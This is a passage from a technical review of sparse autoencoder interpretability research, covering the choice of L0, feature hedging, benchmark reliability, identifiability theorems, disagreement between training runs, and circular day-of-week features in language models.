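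The proof covers a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same directions and which has no constant terms. It also assumes TopK, which uses the same number of latents for every activation. A TopK SAE therefore has the problem even when its L0 matches the average number of features per activation, because some activations contain more features than average. BatchTopK can use more latents for those activations, which is presumably why it recovered every feature at an L0 of 11.

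The proof and the experiments also differ on the role of correlation. In the proof, mixing arises whenever features sometimes occur together, and it is always positive. In the five-feature experiment, mixing had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. The decoder's constant term probably explains the difference. It can supply an omitted feature's average, so tilting helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, since most topics rarely occur with most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a latent for French poetry with a negative component of "Harry Potter".

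### Too many active latents, or too few in the dictionary

If L0 is too high, the SAE can use more latents than it needs, so many different codes reconstruct an activation almost perfectly and squared error barely favors the true directions. In the model with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many correctly, whereas an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. Starting too high was also easier to correct than starting too low. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training found the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

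An SAE can fail much more completely when its codes are too dense. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features. The reconstruction error was close to zero, but the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. Only 0.42 per cent of the features had a latent whose cosine similarity to them was at least 0.95, and even the best of several sparsity penalties fell far short of recovering the features.

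Mixing also occurs when the dictionary has too few latents, whatever the L0. This is the same feature hedging that distorts the inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly, and the decoder's constant term took on the average of the other. When they were negatively correlated, the latent also learned a negative component of the second feature, which a stronger L1 penalty did not remove. An SAE with two latents learned both features despite the correlation.

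To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no added latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new ones now cover. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. Hedging was far stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536.

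### Estimating the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. If two latents for perpendicular features both contain some of a third feature $g$, with shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine similarity rises from zero to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Mixing should therefore raise the average. In the model with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

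The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B at a range of L0s. At layer 5, similarity fell steeply as L0 rose to about 200, then barely changed. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best at an L0 near 200. At layer 12, similarity was lowest around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse by this measure.

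The agreement with probing is good evidence that very low L0s harm the latents. It is weaker evidence for any exact L0, because the curve for layer 5 is nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. A low similarity doesn't show that the directions are real, because random directions would also have an average similarity close to zero. The measure is therefore useful for comparing trained SAEs but not for judging one alone.

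A real model may not have one true L0. In the synthetic experiments, the best L0 depended on the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 25 latents did best with an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. The best L0 may also differ between latents. In Gemma's layer 12, an SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to have some cleaner latents and some more mixed ones than an SAE with an L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU sets a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did better than BatchTopK at high L0. The best value also depends on the purpose. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often helps people interpret latents, while a higher one improves reconstruction and causal editing. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

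### Frontier gains and other measures

SAEBench was designed to find out whether a better frontier means a better SAE in other respects. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures, three dictionary sizes and L0s from 20 to 1,000, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They scored them on eight measures. Five are loss recovered, absorption, sparse probing, causal editing and the interpretability of machine-written descriptions. The other three test what happens when someone suppresses chosen latents:

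- Unlearning suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier for, say, profession that also relies on gender. Switching off the latents for gender should make it better at recognising professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class, which should harm the classifier for that class and no other.

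BatchTopK had the best sparsity-fidelity frontier on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka, with L1 last. The order was different on the other measures, and Matryoshka led on five of them. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-anneal SAEs, which use a variant of the L1 penalty, but had more absorption. L1 SAEs were the worst at reconstruction but the best at single-latent probing when their L0 was above 200. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and interpretability for every architecture, but it worsened absorption and, for most architectures, SCR.

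The measures used in these comparisons are uncertain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations now in SAEBench, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin scored one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95 per cent level.

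| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fall as the SAE trains, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin also used synthetic data to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one, built from the true features. With 10 latents switched off, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones, and TPP scores were unrelated to how well the latents matched the true features. Sparse probing scores did track this match, but they were often too close to the maximum to distinguish good SAEs from one another.

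Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant came out best in each set of runs. The measures agreed more about which SAE was best when the SAEs differed more, so noise is a greater problem for refining a design than for choosing between very different ones.

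The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they led. Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, support the rest. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of the features in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite explaining relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Their more powerful encoder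 seems to exploit accidental overlaps between directions, much as Bricken and colleagues had feared.

No architecture recovered all the features, even though every feature was a direction by design. The dictionary was deliberately too small to hold them all, as dictionaries for language models probably are, so some hedging was expected. Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Chanin is an author of *Sparse but Wrong*, the hedging study, both benchmarks and the audit. But Korznikov and colleagues independently found the same gap between reconstruction and recovery in their own synthetic data.

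### The frontier as a necessary check

Karvonen and colleagues still regard the sparsity-fidelity frontier as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, and there are good reasons to keep using it. An SAE that reconstructs badly has lost information that the model may use, even if its latents look clear. Large gains on the frontier have also tended to coincide with other improvements. In SAEBench, every newer architecture beat the L1 design on absorption, causal editing, SCR and TPP as well as on loss recovered. In Chanin's audit, squared error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure.

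*Sparse but Wrong* shows that a correct dictionary doesn't always reconstruct well. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary fails the reconstruction check. At an L0 of 11, it reconstructs the activations almost perfectly, so a high error would be a good reason to reject a dictionary. Good reconstruction is therefore a fair requirement only when the SAE has enough active latents and a large enough dictionary to represent the features separately. If either number is too small, a lower error may only mean that the latents mix features more, and the sparsity–fidelity frontier doesn't show where this begins.

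### Choosing a point by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of accuracy. To describe one activation, we have to state which latents are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

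$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A lower L0 shortens the list of active latents but usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, so identifying each active latent takes more bits. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the description is 1,405 bits long. Listing all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison overstates the SAE's advantage because its reconstruction explains only 93 per cent of the variance.

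The sparse extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens and a single active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but that figure multiplies the two terms in the bracket. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's description. A dictionary that lists only the activations in one dataset is a harder case, because with 8 billion entries it needs just 40 bits per activation, and pure memorisation would score better under the formula. Counting the bits needed to write down the dictionary fixes this. The formula omits them because a dictionary of fixed size adds few bits per activation in a large dataset, but this one grows with the dataset.

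Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the description-length criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest had latents that looked like small fragments. An SAE with intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This result is sensible, but strokes are features of the images, and nobody checked them against a model's computation.

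Using description length instead of L0 also changes when merging features improves the score. Suppose two features are each present on 10 per cent of tokens. Giving their combination its own latent always lowers L0. If the features are independent, however, the extra latent raises the length needed to state which latents are on from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If they occur together on 5 per cent of tokens, it reduces the length to 0.86 bits. Description length therefore discourages merging only when features are weakly correlated, and two features that the model represents separately would still be merged if they often occurred together.

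Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the practical objection that the criterion cannot select an L0 for a dictionary of a given size. The SAEs under comparison must reconstruct about equally well, but changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes the error. The criterion can still compare a small, dense SAE with a large, sparse one.

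## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Researchers need a criterion such as description length only because several dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well. Under some conditions, only one decomposition fits the data, up to the order of the latents, and the decomposition is then called identifiable. If language models met these conditions, an SAE that reconstructed activations almost perfectly from few latents would have to find the directions that make up those activations.

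### Conditions for uniqueness

Suppose first that we know the dictionary $D$ and only want the code. No activation contains more than $K$ features, and any $2K$ of the directions are linearly independent, so none of them is a combination of the others. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $K$ active entries gave the same activation, then

$$D(z - z') = 0$$

The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so independence means it must be zero and the two codes are the same. Without independence, the codes can differ. For example, three directions in a plane that point east, north and north-east are not independent. The point (2, 1) can be written using two of them as two steps east and one north, or as one step east and $\sqrt2$ steps north-east.

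Reconstructions are never perfect, so the directions must also not be too similar. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.99, replacing one with the other at strength 1 adds a squared error of only 0.02. The restricted isometry property excludes such cases by requiring any small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular. One version of it is

$$\lVert Dv \rVert \ge \gamma\,\lVert v \rVert$$

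for a fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two activations that differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ then have codes that differ by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

The number of dimensions needed to recover a code with $K$ active features out of $N$ grows in proportion to $K\ln(N/K)$. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) review this classical result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. For 200 active features out of a million, $K\ln(N/K)$ is about 1,700, and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. But the expression leaves out a constant factor, so we can't say whether a model of this size has enough dimensions.

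An SAE also has to find the dictionary, which requires the features to occur in varied combinations. Suppose each activation contains two features. Activations with $f_1$ and $f_2$ fill part of one plane, and activations with $f_1$ and $f_3$ fill part of another. The two planes meet in a single line, which identifies the direction of $f_1$.

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ always occur together, there is no second plane. Suppose they are perpendicular and their strengths vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5. Every activation then lies between the two directions, at least 18 degrees from each. Two latents along $f_1$ and $f_2$ reconstruct all of these activations perfectly, but so do two latents each tilted 10 degrees from one of these directions towards the other. L0 is 2 for both pairs, and the L1 penalty is lower for the tilted pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that,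 without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always co-occur.

### The atomic theory

The strongest theoretical defence of the SAE objective comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate, which is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. There is a dictionary $A$ of $M$ directions such that

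$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

for every text $x$, where $f(x)$ is the model's representation of the text and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, all positive. The directions must also satisfy the condition on $\lVert Dv \rVert$ above. Peng and colleagues call the entries of $z$ atomic features.

Their uniqueness theorem also requires a condition they call richness. Every set of $K$ features must occur together in some text, and the features' strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains all the resulting codes. Under these conditions, no dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and $A$ is the only dictionary with $M$ directions that can do so with $K$. A smaller dictionary can do so only by using at least $2K$ latents on some texts.

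Merging the latents for coloured shapes halved the number of active latents without adding any error only because every strength in that example was 1. This violates richness, so the case is not a counterexample. Once the strengths vary independently, a single merged latent can no longer rebuild every activation exactly.

A language model's activations are unlikely to meet the richness requirement. For instance, a single word can't start with both S and T, so the features for those letters never occur together. The theorem also applies only when a large enough dictionary describes the activations exactly, whereas real SAEs leave errors and are probably too small.

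A second theorem, the recovery principle, therefore deals with dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers, to any chosen accuracy, every feature with

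$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Keeping the $m$ most common features and dropping the rest costs an error roughly in proportion to $T(m)$. A dictionary that badly distorted a much more common feature would do worse than this, so it could not be close to optimal. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the dictionary recovers a longer and longer list of features in order of how common they are.

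This weaker result requires less variety. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and feature strengths must vary over their whole range. But every text must contain exactly $K$ features and the SAE must use exactly $K$ latents, so the theorem assumes that the right L0 is already known.

The number of features covered by the guarantee also grows slowly with the dictionary size $m$. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, that number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 32 times larger has 5.7 times as many guaranteed features. With $\alpha = 1.1$, closer to the pattern of word frequencies in English, it has only 37 per cent more. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger proportion of features than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues think the bound can be improved.

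A parent and child feature violate the condition that each must sometimes occur without the other, so a third theorem treats them separately. It covers families of one parent and two children, and promises latents that fire on the right texts, though not latents with the right directions. The directions are not unique, because

$$a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 = (a_1 + \lambda a_2)\,f_1 + a_2\,(f_2 - \lambda f_1)$$

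For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the right-hand side has the same firing pattern as the left. Absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$, in which the parent's strength becomes $a_1 - a_2$ and drops to zero if both features have strength 1. The theorem's assumption that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent rules this out, because $a_1 - a_2$ would then be negative, which an SAE with only positive strengths can't represent. If the child is never stronger than the parent, absorption remains possible.

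### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, typically for search. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model.

If larger dictionaries extend the same list of features, latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. The researchers paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between its two directions was at least 0.7. The table also gives the share of latents that recurred in another SAE of the same size trained from a different random start.

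| Latents | Active latents | Recurring in a second run, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The main result of about 70 per cent is for the SAEs with 4,096 latents, which did best of these three sizes. The number of persistent latents still grows with SAE size, as the theory predicts, rising from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 on Gemini. More common latents were also more likely to persist. When the researchers compared firing patterns instead of directions, 60 per cent of the 4,096 latents persisted on Gemini and 66 per cent on Nemotron.

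A latent can count as a match and still mix features, because the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, a latent for words that start with "ab" also contained a fair amount of the general direction for "a". Its similarity to the "ab" latent in the largest SAE was still about 0.85, so it would count as a match.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common to both. Among SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five datasets, some with Wikipedia-based text and some without, pairs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance and does not reward sparsity, the share was at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent. Similarity between datasets is therefore not enough to make every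 method find matching directions in them.

Finally, the theory predicts that large enough SAEs recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: the first letter and first two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they picked the latent that identified it best, then scored it on new examples, counting both misses and false alarms. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This fits the prediction, but a larger dictionary also offers more latents to choose from, which could itself raise the scores.

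Together, the tests are good evidence that TopK SAEs repeatedly find much of the same structure in these two models. Nobody has yet run these tests on the residual stream of a language model, though the researchers name this as a natural next step.

### Features that cancel out

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* by solving a simplified SAE exactly. Its encoder and decoder use the same directions, it has no constant terms, and its loss has no sparsity penalty. If the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, then latents along the true directions are an optimal solution, but the feature strengths they give can be badly wrong.

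In one example from Cui and colleagues, the feature directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two features mostly cancel, so the activation is $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and the SAE's code is $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0)$. The second feature is the strongest, but its value in the code is only 0.2, less than the first feature's 0.5. Cui et al. call this feature shrinking. An L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, but feature shrinking happens even without a penalty.

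The code can also leave out features that are present. For three features with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the code is $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$, which is zero for the second and third features.

Such an SAE provably recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, when practically no activation contains more than one feature. The proof requires all directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $2n$ such directions, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow. In experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, latents did respond to fewer different features as the features became rarer.

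The two theories disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. No method could recover the two strengths from it, and neither could the model's later layers. Peng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the features present are few enough, and their directions distinct enough, for the activation to determine them. Which theory better describes a language model depends on how many features the model writes into an activation at once, which nobody knows.

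### The encoder's approximation gap

Part of the loss in the vanishing example is avoidable. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search for the best code would find 0.4 and 0.2, which rebuild the activation exactly, but the one-step encoder finds only 0.3 and 0.

In this dictionary, latent 1 should be on whenever the activation points within 120 degrees of $f_1$, an arc of 240 degrees. The encoder compares one weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, so the boundary between on and off is a straight line. A line through the origin leaves an arc of only 180 degrees on each side, and moving the line off the origin doesn't give the right answer for activations of every length.

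This difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap, because an "amortised" encoder learns one quick rule for all activations instead of searching anew for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-step encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be present at once, even if the activation determines the right code. Their theorem concerns all possible sparse codes, so an encoder could still do well on the combinations of features that are common in practice.

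It is less clear that a better encoder brings the latents closer to what the model uses. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with extra layers gave more interpretable latents. But Engels and colleagues found that an iterative search barely improved the reconstructions they tested, and on SynthSAEBench the SAEs with the most powerful encoder matched the true features poorly.

### Disagreement between training runs

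An identifiable decomposition should come out the same every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

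SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama-3-8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the latent matched to it in the other run was almost unrelated. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way rather than listing the features a model truly uses.

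The atomic theory explains much of this disagreement, because it predicts agreement only on common features. Overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, both in Paulo and Belrose's runs and in the Gemini runs, as we would expect if the extra latents go to rarer features. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement probably comes from latents that are not fully trained. Some also comes from arbitrary ways of dividing up one dominant direction, but this involves few latents.

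Firing frequency only partly explains which latents recur across runs, though. On Pythia-160M, the latents that fired most often tended to recur in all nine runs, while those that fired least often tended to recur in none. But many unshared latents fired more often than the typical shared one, which the theory does not obviously explain.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make SAEs agree by bringing them closer to the classical conditions. They prove that two runs should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction error is low, latents fire in varied combinations, and those that fire together are close to perpendicular. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because two encoders can share a dictionary and still produce different codes, as in the example with east, north and north-east.

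Three changes were made to a TopK SAE, one after another. The table shows the average similarity of paired directions across runs, and the code overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| SAE | Direction similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
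|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on similar directions added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, all three changes together make the runs agree almost perfectly, though the true strengths there could be negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, the same combination had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Pythia's activations also may not meet the conditions. The reconstruction error was still far from zero, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small.

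Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two different dictionaries can't both be the true one. Agreement isn't sufficient, though, because every run can learn the same distortion if the objective rewards it. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do, yet the L1 design does worse on absorption and understates every feature's strength.

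### Disagreement between dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs of different sizes converge on one set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

To compare SAEs of two sizes, the researchers inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and the researchers could instead use it to replace the corresponding latents. Smaller SAEs miss some information altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no closely similar latent in the smallest,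 including one for the phrase "make sure".

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if combining them. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This is the experiment that split "Einstein" into several parts. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. Its latents were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives the complete list of basic units, and that users should choose a size to suit their task.

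The atomic theory predicts the new latents in larger SAEs. The combined latents need a further explanation, which Peng and colleagues sketch using a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one latent for the family, the best latent is mostly "pet" and fires for every pet. If it has two, the best latents are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general latent has split. If it has three, it can represent each feature separately, and a latent for all pets returns.

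The Gemini SAEs show this pattern for words that start with "a". The best latent for the letter fired on 96 per cent of words that start with "ab" in the SAE with 512 latents, 24 per cent in the one with 2,048, and 95 per cent in the one with 131,072. However, the researchers had also raised the number of active latents (L0) from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. Too low an L0 therefore seems to have caused much of the splitting, and a larger dictionary may not fix it by itself.

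The same could be true of the GPT-2 results. The dictionary grew 128-fold from the smallest of those SAEs to the largest, but L0 only rose from 35 to 44. Raising L0 along with dictionary size would directly test whether the largest dictionaries still break down into parts.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that splitting always ends. Dorrell shows that with an L1 penalty and a wide enough dictionary, one optimal solution gives every training activation its own latent. The recovery principle avoids this by fixing the number of active latents, keeping the dictionary smaller than the number of features, and excluding dictionaries with nearly parallel directions. Ordinary TopK training enforces only the first restriction. If a dictionary grew larger than the true number of features, the theory would not rule out splitting.

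### A unique decomposition of the data

The conditions for uniqueness concern only the activations. If we replaced every later layer, the activations and their unique decomposition would stay the same, but the variables that the later layers read could change. For example, suppose that activations contain "red" and "circle" as separate features, and that the next layer reads only the sum of their strengths. The model then computes with that sum, but no latent in the unique dictionary represents it.

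Transformers with random weights are another example. Their layers can preserve the sparsity of text, and if they also map the features to distinct directions, the decomposition can meet every condition for uniqueness. It would then correctly describe how the activations arise from the text, even though the network has learned nothing.

In a trained model the link is probably closer, because training adjusts the activations together with the layers that use them. Agreement between separately trained models would be one sign of this. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, which have 131,072 latents each, and found about 11,000 pairs of latents whose firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.7. But both models learned from human text, so the shared latents may reflect the text rather than a shared way of computing. The experiments also can't show whether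 the latents match variables that a model uses later, because the vectors they examined are the models' final outputs, which no later layer uses.

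## Features that are not single directions, and activity that is not sparse

The uniqueness theorems assume that activations really are sparse sums of directions. In the atomic theory, for example, every feature has exactly one. This picture combines three claims:

- Each feature lies along a single direction.
- An activation is the sum of its features' separate contributions.
- Only a few features are present at once.

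Any of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold. A model could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction. It could represent "Monday" along one direction in English text and another in code, so that the feature's contribution depends on what else is present. Or it could give a feature, such as the token's position in the sentence, its own direction but use that direction on every token. An SAE can reach a low reconstruction error in all of these cases, so a low error is weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

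### Circles for days and months

The best-known evidence against single directions comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be two features if they varied independently. Dog breeds that each had their own direction would also be separate features, because only one is present at a time. A circle can't be split either way, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

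"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used SAEs to look for features that are not single directions. If sparsity discourages using two latents at once, an SAE should cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored how irreducible the resulting shapes were. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively by this score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

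To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. A plane found through the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the same layer's activations. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the SAE's plane worked far better. The SAE had evidently picked up the feature, although no single latent represented it.

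Replacing the rest of the activation with an average removes any other route to the answer, so the experiment shows that the circle can determine the answer by itself, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. A model that has a circle also doesn't necessarily use it. GPT-2 has one for days but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. Feucht and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama solves problems of this kind by ordinary base-10 addition.

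### A ring or seven points?

The circle for days is drawn through seven clusters of activations, and in most text no activations fall between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the model represents time continuously around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven discrete states.

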